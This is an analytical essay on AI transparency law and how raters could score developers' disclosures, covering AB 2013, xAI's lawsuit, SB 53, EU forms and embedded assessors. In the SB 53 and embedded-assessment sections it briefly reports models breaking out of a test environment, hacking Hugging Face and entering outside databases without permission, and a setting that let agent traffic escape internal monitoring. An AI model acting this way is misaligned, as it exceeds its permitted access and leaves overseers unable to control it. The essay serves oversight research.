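Johnston also tested for boilerplate by asking Claude to write a deliberately vague summary for an imaginary AI company. Some of the phrases it produced were nearly identical to Anthropic's. A reader can't learn much about a company from a passage that a model could write without knowing anything about that company. A detection tool also classified Anthropic's whole document as AI-generated, but that matters less, because a company could give a model accurate facts to write up. Johnston acknowledges that an outsider can't easily judge how well the document reflects Anthropic's practices.

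Johnston nevertheless thinks Anthropic's summary may be the best in the industry. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found "almost nothing of interest" in the training data document from Thinking Machines, another AI developer. Inflection AI explained in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) that its datasets further its mission to build models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". Other developers probably wouldn't publish that sentence, so it isn't boilerplate, but it contains no information about the data.

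### How little the law asked for

The companies can reply that they gave a high-level summary because the law requires one. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the statute does not specify how detailed a summary must be. California's Attorney General had also issued no guidance when the law took effect. Goodwin expected other developers to model their summaries on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. If they do, generic wording will become the normal way to comply. Similarly, the SEC sent fewer letters about risk factors that used the usual industry wording.

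More detail would not necessarily have helped the people the law is meant to serve. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches the aims of such laws to the information each aim requires. An illustrator who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular drawing needs to be able to look that drawing up, because a list of every dataset the developer used might not tell them. Shen and colleagues call this kind of lookup membership access, and no current policy requires it.

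Johnston criticizes the law for requiring disclosure of the date of first use but not of whether the data includes information about biological weapons, which a safety researcher would much rather know.

The companies disclosed little, but the law mostly required little. It did require some facts, such as the date of first use, that Anthropic did not supply. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, and the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. A detailed summary could cost a company much more, because copyright owners can use it as evidence. According to Johnston, Anthropic faces a $1.5 billion settlement over claims about its training data. The state would have to prove 600,000 violations to collect that much.

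### The same companies on a European form

The EU also requires summaries of training data, but developers must use a set form. In its summary for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic reports that its crawlers collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. Its California summary lacked this kind of detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one model instead of describing all the company's systems together.

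Companies seem to give dates when a form has a box for them. But in the box for a "comprehensive description" of online sources, Anthropic gave a vague answer, writing that its crawlers "may be exposed to a wide variety of content and online sources". In another box it was a little more specific, mentioning technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites and mathematics sites.

The form may be only part of the reason Anthropic filled it in properly. The European Commission could fine developers from August 2026, the month of Anthropic's summary, so the threat of a fine may also have encouraged the company.

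Companies may also give false answers on precise forms if nobody checks them. Shen and colleagues give the example of nutrition labels in the United States, which list figures in a standard format. The Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products were labeled with incorrect vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this kind of sampling.

### xAI's lawsuit

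Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued California over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, takes trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague. The next day, xAI published a limited summary that it said revealed no trade secrets.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while xAI's case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found the complaint too general. xAI argued that differences between companies' datasets can be valuable, but it did not allege that any of its own datasets were unusual. Bernal did agree that xAI faced a real risk of enforcement, since the state would not rule out taking action against it. A developer therefore can't be sure that a generic summary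 is enough.

California's lawyers answer the trade secrets claim by arguing that the law requires only high-level descriptions. Sokhansanj expected that argument to become stronger if the state accepted the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic, because they revealed so little. But to answer the First Amendment claim, the state has to show that the summaries are useful to consumers. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use them, but allowed that the litigation might demonstrate "the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries". As developers publish more boilerplate, it becomes easier to argue that the law achieves nothing.

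The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The lower court has paused the rest of the case, but developers still have to publish their summaries in the meantime.

The appeal also matters for safety disclosures because, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains, a broad First Amendment ruling could affect the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the law xAI is challenging, thought xAI would probably lose but that a win could have very large consequences. The Knight Institute argues in its brief supporting the law, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that courts should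 apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, California's main law on AI safety, has applied since January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The law separately defines "large" developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

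Before releasing a new model of this kind, a developer must publish a transparency report. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The law firm ZwillGen says a developer can meet these obligations by publishing a system card.

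The law doesn't set a minimum level of detail for these summaries. It doesn't ask for the number of questions in a test, a human baseline or an account of the elicitation. This invented passage covers the first three subjects:

> We assessed the model for catastrophic risk under our framework. The results indicated that the risk was low. An outside organisation took part in some of the testing.

Large developers usually publish far more than this, but they already did so before the law existed. If one of them cut its next system card to a few such sentences, the Attorney General could not point to an explicit standard in the statute that it had violated.

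SB 53 handles redactions better. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer that replaces a sensitive passage with general remarks does not have to explain the change, so the rule may unintentionally favour boilerplate over open redaction.

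New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around such laws.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of developers that sign it. They agree to report how they elicited a model's abilities, how its scores compare with human baselines, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for accepting the risk. The last requirement is close to the falsification condition missing from 2025 system cards. But the full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. A rater who relies on public documents could therefore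 give a low score to a developer that reported all of this information to the AI Office.

### The first year under SB 53

In November, about a year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, reviewed the law in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Over that year, several hypothetical dangers had become documented incidents. For example, models exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without permission.

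Carnegie's report describes the law as an attempt to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what they say. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. The report also concludes that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, but these conclusions are unfavorable to a law that relies so much on companies' own accounts.

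ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), written before SB 53 took effect, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify whether companies comply, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. METR's investigation of Anthropic was the kind of check that could provide this verification, but it required Anthropic's permission.

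Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* takes a more favourable view. Companies must update their frameworks every year, send regulators quarterly summaries and report incidents, so the state learns about problems continuously. The incident reports may well be the most useful part, because a developer can't describe a particular break-in in words that would fit every other company. Their value depends on developers noticing incidents and reporting them honestly.

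Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic asked that California be able to seek court orders against models that pose a serious risk, Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (2026). A judge deciding whether to block a release would need to know how dangerous the model was, and a list of the subjects its developer had disclosed information about would be little help.

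### Why liability pushes both ways

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer also has to follow the framework it publishes, and breaking either rule can cost up to $1 million per violation.

The second rule gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. Suppose a developer promises to run a particular virology test before every release, releases ten models a year, and has a 5% chance of skipping the test each time. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer promises "appropriate testing" instead, almost nobody could prove a breach.

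The fines would hardly trouble a large developer. In this example, it would expect an average of one breach every two years, so its fines would average at most $500,000 a year, or 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Bad publicity would probably worry it more.

The same penalty makes a specific promise more credible, just as a warranty makes a seller's claim more credible in Grossman's argument. A regulator that wants specific promises could require every framework to name its tests, so that no company would be at a disadvantage for naming them. But developers might then keep running an outdated test because their framework named it.

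SB 53's rule against false statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so a developer can publish a precise, honest estimate that later turns out to be wrong. The rule also covers misleading statements, so it should discourage some vague ones. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was true, but it is unclear whether a court would call it misleading, or even treat it as a statement about catastrophic risk.

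### One risk in two documents

Anthropic described that same risk, AI accelerating its own development, in securities filings. In those filings, it first told investors that it might soon meet its policy's threshold, and later that it had.

The safety documents give the numbers, which are the doubling in the policy and the upper limit of 2 in the August report. The statements to investors about the threshold contain no such figure, but they do say whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, which the public version of the August report left open.

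Timing explains some of this difference, since the risk report covered the months up to July, and the law may explain some too. Judges have ruled against companies for describing something already happening as a mere possibility, so once Anthropic had concluded that it met the threshold, keeping the earlier wording in the filing would have been risky. Securities law gave the company a good reason to state its conclusion, but no obvious reason to publish the estimate behind it.

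### When government agencies fill in the list

Australia's government agencies have fewer trade secrets and lawsuits to worry about than private companies do, and the government's AI policy requires most of them to publish a statement about how they use AI. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for these statements in November 2025, more than a year after the government introduced the policy. The search found 101 statements and confirmed that another 72 agencies had none. Checking for presence was a very good way to discover that about 42% of the agencies had not met the most basic requirement, at least under a title that made the statement easy to find.

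Pan and colleagues then sorted all 2,923 sentences in the statements by subject.

| Subject | Share of statements that mention it |
|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 100% |
| When the agency updated or will update the statement | 98% |
| Measures to monitor AI | Over 92% |
| Usage patterns | Over 91% |
| What the agency means by AI | 41% |

The typical statement is only about 500 words long but contains an average of 8.2 passages on compliance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the statements put more emphasis on governance than on describing the AI systems.

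An agency counts towards the monitoring figure whether it describes a monthly audit in detail or mentions in passing that it oversees its AI. Without a definition of AI, a reader may not even know what the agency is monitoring. One agency might mean only a chatbot that helps staff draft emails, while another might include software that picks out benefit claims for investigation. A person whose payments have stopped would want to know whether such software was involved, and what the agency found when it checked the software's decisions.

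The government's standard also requires clear, plain language. Pan and colleagues had GPT-5 score each statement on four aspects of this, one point each, and the average was 1.55 out of 4. Every statement got the point for inclusive language, and none got the point for simple words. GPT-5 marked harshly, objecting to words such as "assess" and "prepare", and the team compared its marks with a human's on only ten statements. But a readability formula also suggested that a typical reader would need some college education to understand the statements.

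## Scoring rules that generic text would find harder to satisfy

Whether a developer can earn a point with an empty sentence depends on the rater's rule. Suppose a rater's list asks, "Are elicitation methods disclosed?", and a system card contains this invented answer:

> We used a range of elicitation techniques, including careful prompting and access to relevant tools, to bring out the model's full capabilities.

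The rater could accept any mention of elicitation or require specific facts about it. The rater could also check whether the sentence could appear unchanged in another developer's card (a substitution test) and whether a reader could work out the release decision from the result and threshold in the card (a reconstruction test).

### Any mention, or named facts

If any mention of elicitation earns the point, a rater can check a card in a minute or two, and two raters will rarely disagree. The rule withholds the point from cards that don't discuss elicitation at all, but a developer can satisfy it by adding one sentence, without changing how it tests its models.

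A stricter rater could require the developer to state its methods, the number of attempts at each question, the tools, and the compute limits. The answer would fail all four requirements. "Careful prompting" doesn't describe a method that anyone could repeat, and "relevant tools" could mean a calculator or a web browser.

STREAM's elicitation criterion works much like this. At a minimum, McCaslin and colleagues require an account of how testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, and whether it had tools or scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task). Full credit also requires details such as the time or length limits, how testers designed the prompts, and the data used in any fine-tuning.

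These details can determine the outcome of a test. In one of their invented examples, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, more resources and the best of five answers. In another, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If both examples described the same test, the model would look safe under standard conditions but need further testing after scoring 63.7% with the extra help.

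Named facts take longer to check because the rater has to find each one, but raters should still largely agree. McCaslin and colleagues had five people try a draft of STREAM on two model reports, then clarified the wording. Even so, Reed and colleagues found that applying the finished version "unavoidably required some subjective judgement".

A developer could game this rule with precise but irrelevant numbers:

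> We prompted the model to reason step by step and gave it up to five attempts at some questions. It had a calculator, and our safety testing used 31,000 GPU-hours in the first half of 2026.

All four facts are present and could be true. But the model may have had only one attempt at nearly every question, a calculator is unlikely to help much with virology, and the figure for GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) covers every safety test the company ran.

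### Could another developer have published it?

The generic answer also fails the substitution test, because almost any developer could truthfully publish it. A reworded version would fail for the same reason, though software that looks for shared phrases would miss it.

Raters have to know or imagine what other developers do, so they would probably agree less often than they would about named facts. A rater could make the judgment easier to check by naming a set-up that would make the sentence false. For example, "We gave the model five attempts at every question" is false of any developer that allowed only one, but it's hard to think of a developer that didn't use "a range of elicitation techniques".

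Graded scales also require raters to judge how much a passage contains, which takes work. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% to 100%. A company earned less for saying it "may consider" a step than for saying it will take that step. Two researchers drafted the 780 scores, two more reviewed them, and the team wrote over 100,000 words of explanations and suggestions, or about 130 words per score. They acknowledge that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp.

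Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, so no company came close to full marks by covering the right subjects. But companies can also learn what a graded scale rewards. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. SaferAI's advice may have made the framework better, or just closer to what SaferAI looks for.

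The substitution test is also easy to fool, because no other developer is likely to have used exactly 31,000 GPU-hours. And it can fail a useful answer:

> We ran the model in Inspect's ReAct agent with no extra tools, one attempt per question and a limit of 10,000 tokens.

Inspect is open-source testing software, so outsiders could use the same set-up. Any developer that had used Inspect could publish this sentence, but a shared set-up helps readers compare models. McCaslin and colleagues accept the name of an open-source framework as an adequate description of the scaffolding. A rater who deducted points for shared methods would push developers towards tests that nobody could compare, so the substitution test is better for picking out passages to reread than for scoring them.

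### Could a reader work out the decision?

For the reconstruction test, the rater hides the developer's conclusion and asks a reader to work it out from the rest of the card. This invented answer would pass:

> The model scored 49% on 200 virology questions with one attempt at each. It scored 57% when it could search the web and reason step by step, and we took the most common of five answers, each up to 20,000 tokens long. Before testing, we told Fernhill Labs that we would add stronger safeguards if its score reached 60%.

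A reader can conclude that the developer released the model without the stronger safeguards, and can also dispute that decision. The higher score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the model's true rate could easily be above 60%. Better elicitation had already raised the score by 8 points, and a little more improvement might have raised it by another 3.

The rater should ask which result would have changed the decision, rather than what the decision was. Nearly every system card accompanies a release, so a reader who guessed "they released it" without opening the card would nearly always be right. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer lists five conditions and promises to raise its risk rating if at least three are met. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. The developer shares the list with the British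 and American government institutes before testing. With a rule like that, a reader can work out the conclusion even when the test results disagree.

Reconstruction takes the most labour, because an expert has to read everything in the card that bears on the decision. It also disadvantages developers that weigh all their evidence together without a fixed rule, though they could pass by publishing the indicative results that Reed and colleagues recommend. Agreement is at least easy to measure. The card is clear if three experts read it separately and all answer "60%", but not if they answer "50%", "65%" and "I can't tell".

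A developer can game the test by choosing a threshold that its model is unlikely to reach, and Stelling and colleagues concede that their criteria would not detect this. A developer can also remove a threshold that has become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version, in August 2025, omitted. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. A reader trying to reconstruct xAI's decisions would have noticed the omission immediately, but a rater checking only whether xAI had a framework would not.

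The table shows how the four invented answers do.

| Answer | Any mention | Named facts | Substitution | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A range of elicitation techniques" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Irrelevant numbers | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Inspect, with one attempt | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Scores and a threshold | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

### Good reasons for silence

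Developers should withhold some details, such as ways past a model's safeguards or test questions that later models could memorise. A rater who gives no credit for withheld details makes developers choose between their score and security. But if the rater accepts any stated reason, writing "withheld for security reasons" becomes the easiest way to earn the point.

STREAM handles sensitive details through attestation by an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, whose statement appears in the model card. McCaslin and colleagues don't penalise a developer for omitting such details if the card confirms that the developer shared those specific details with that party. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish as much about elicitation as they safely can and have an independent party verify that the whole process followed best practice.

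An attestation can easily become boilerplate itself:

> An independent expert reviewed our elicitation methods and found them appropriate.

To be useful, it has to tell readers enough to judge the review:

> Two of our staff at Fernhill Labs spent four days with the unpublished prompts and jailbreaks for the virology test. We reran 40 of the 200 questions and got similar results. The methods were as strong as our own, except that nobody had fine-tuned the model, and fine-tuning might have raised its score. The developer paid us a fixed fee and could correct factual errors but not change our conclusions.

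Readers now know who looked, what they saw, what they did with it and who controlled the text. They can object that 40 questions are too few to detect a difference of a few points. The remark about fine-tuning is probably the most valuable part, because readers can learn from it whether the score might be too high or too low.

Readers also benefit from knowing how often the attesting party refuses to attest. If it would approve 99% of strong set-ups and 95% of weak ones, its approval should barely change a reader's confidence in a set-up. An organisation that attests for several developers could publish how many times it has refused or added a reservation.

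### Assessors inside the company

An outside reviewer who sees only what the developer hands over may miss problems elsewhere. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have, usually while working in the company's offices.

METR conducted the first trial in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitoring ignored it. A rater asking whether Anthropic monitors its internal agents would rightly have answered yes, but could hardly have discovered this flaw from a system card.

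In July and August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except an agreed description of the visit's scope and terms.

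Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay in place continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Other industries have precedents for a continuous presence. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Under the proposal, a developer could redact sensitive information but not a finding that merely made it look bad. The evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

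The proposal focuses on the risks of AI companies using their own models internally. But it would give evaluators access to records that include elicitation logs, so an embedded assessor could also attest to the hidden prompts in the virology example.

Assessors who work beside a company's staff for months may come to sympathize with them or hope to be hired. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, making them wait before they can join a company they have assessed, and having off-site colleagues review their findings. These rules could make assessors harder to recruit, since few people are qualified.

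The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded assessors, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised them ongoing access. Raters could therefore soon add "The developer hosts embedded assessors" to their lists. Charnock and colleagues warn that merely announcing that a review took place could create "a false sense of security", because people may assume that a company that agreed to a review passed it.

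### Software can choose what people read

Few raters have the resources for an expert to read every passage, but software can help them choose which passages to review. It can flag an answer that has no names or figures, or one that hasn't changed since the previous model's disclosure. An answer with irrelevant numbers could still pass both checks.

Language models can cheaply judge a disclosure's meaning, not just count its words. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) had three language models label each part of an AI model's documentation as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and used the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. They argue that this method is hard to game because superficial statements score lower than detailed ones, but they don't report checking the labels against human judgments.

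Some of the Atlas's results need that check. It put both xAI and Anthropic at about 80%, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave xAI 14 and Anthropic 46 out of 100 in the same month. The gap doesn't prove the software was wrong, because the two projects use different questions and the Atlas gives nearly half its weight to safety. A rater would still want to know why xAI scored so high before publishing the figure.

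*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with legal experts on 120 extracts from technical documents about fictional AI systems. Three experts and ten models rated each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 extracts. Its agreement score was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement.

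Other models rated the extracts too highly. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of them above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its bias but made its ratings worse in other ways. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

The experts often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.651 on a similar scale. One expert gave an extract about credit scoring a 1, and two others gave it a 5. A model that matches their median therefore matches a score that some of the lawyers would dispute. The extracts may also be easier to judge than real system cards, because a language model wrote them and was told to include particular violations in most of them.

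Results on real policy documents are less encouraging. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), a language model's scores for AI safety documents differed from those of human experts by an average of 1 to 2 points on a 5-point scale, although the experts mostly agreed with each other. The paper recommends using the system to draft summaries and find possible differences for people to review.

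Raters who use a language model should therefore test it on passages that people have already scored, and publish the results. *LLJ Cards* (2026) offers a template for documenting these tests. Raters should also avoid relying on a single company's model. McCaslin and colleagues note research which found that automated graders can recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably. Claude would be a poor choice to grade Anthropic's card, for example, if it had helped to write the card.

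Even imperfect grading software can save a lot of work if it is used only to choose which answers people read. Suppose ten developers each answer 20 items, and 40 of the 200 answers are empty. If the software flags 90% of the empty answers and 10% of the rest, people would read 36 + 16 = 52 answers instead of 200 and miss four empty ones. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers, to estimate how many empty ones the software misses and to keep developers from avoiding human review by learning what it flags.

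Language models also make the problem worse, because companies can use them to produce plausible generic text with almost no effort. A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote all 120 extracts for Marino and colleagues. The experts rated how plausible it was that a large company might hand over such a document, and their median rating was 4 out of 5. A polished account of a testing programme used to be some evidence that a company had one, because writing it took effort.

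Automated tools can also give companies generic text. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tools that help companies find out what the Act requires. The tools' reports often restated the law's obligations without explaining who should do what, and Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these reports could create a "false sense of compliance". Only two of the tools use AI, so the study reveals little about language models.

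### A better yes-or-no question

Defenders of simple indicators can reply that most of this machinery is unnecessary if raters ask better questions. The trouble with "Are elicitation methods disclosed?" is that it doesn't ask for a fact. A rater could replace it with these items:

- Does the card give the number of attempts at each question in this test?
- Does it list the tools the model had in this test, or state that it had none?
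- Does it give the time or token limit for each answer in this test?
- Does it give the score that would have changed the decision, and state whether the developer set it before testing?

The generic answer fails all four items. The answer with irrelevant numbers earns at most one point, for the calculator, because "up to five attempts at some questions" doesn't give the number for each question and the GPU-hours aren't a limit on anything. Each item still has a yes-or-no answer that a rater can check in a few minutes. The last item checks much of what the reconstruction test does, without needing an expert.

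McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM on this principle. They chose concrete questions, such as whether a report describes the question-writers' experience in the field, over vague ones, such as whether it describes how the test was developed. They also wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were often enough. The transparency index's scorers didn't agree less when its questions became stricter in 2025, which also supports the defenders.

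Requiring developers to say when a model was tested without tools is useful because otherwise a rater can't tell whether the testers provided none or the developer forgot to mention them. A developer that writes "none" has also made a claim that a former employee could contradict.

If a rater averaged the items, a developer could answer the three easy questions, skip the one about the threshold and still score 75%. McCaslin and colleagues avoid this by treating a report as insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. A rater could apply the same rule to the few facts that readers most need.

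Better questions can't establish whether the developer's answers were good enough. The developer that reported 57% after five attempts would earn all four points, and so would one that allowed a single attempt and set its threshold at 95%. An expert has to judge whether ten attempts would have pushed the first model past 60%, or whether 95% was a sensible threshold. But an expert with those facts can start immediately, and with ten developers there might be only ten such decisions to examine each year for a given risk.
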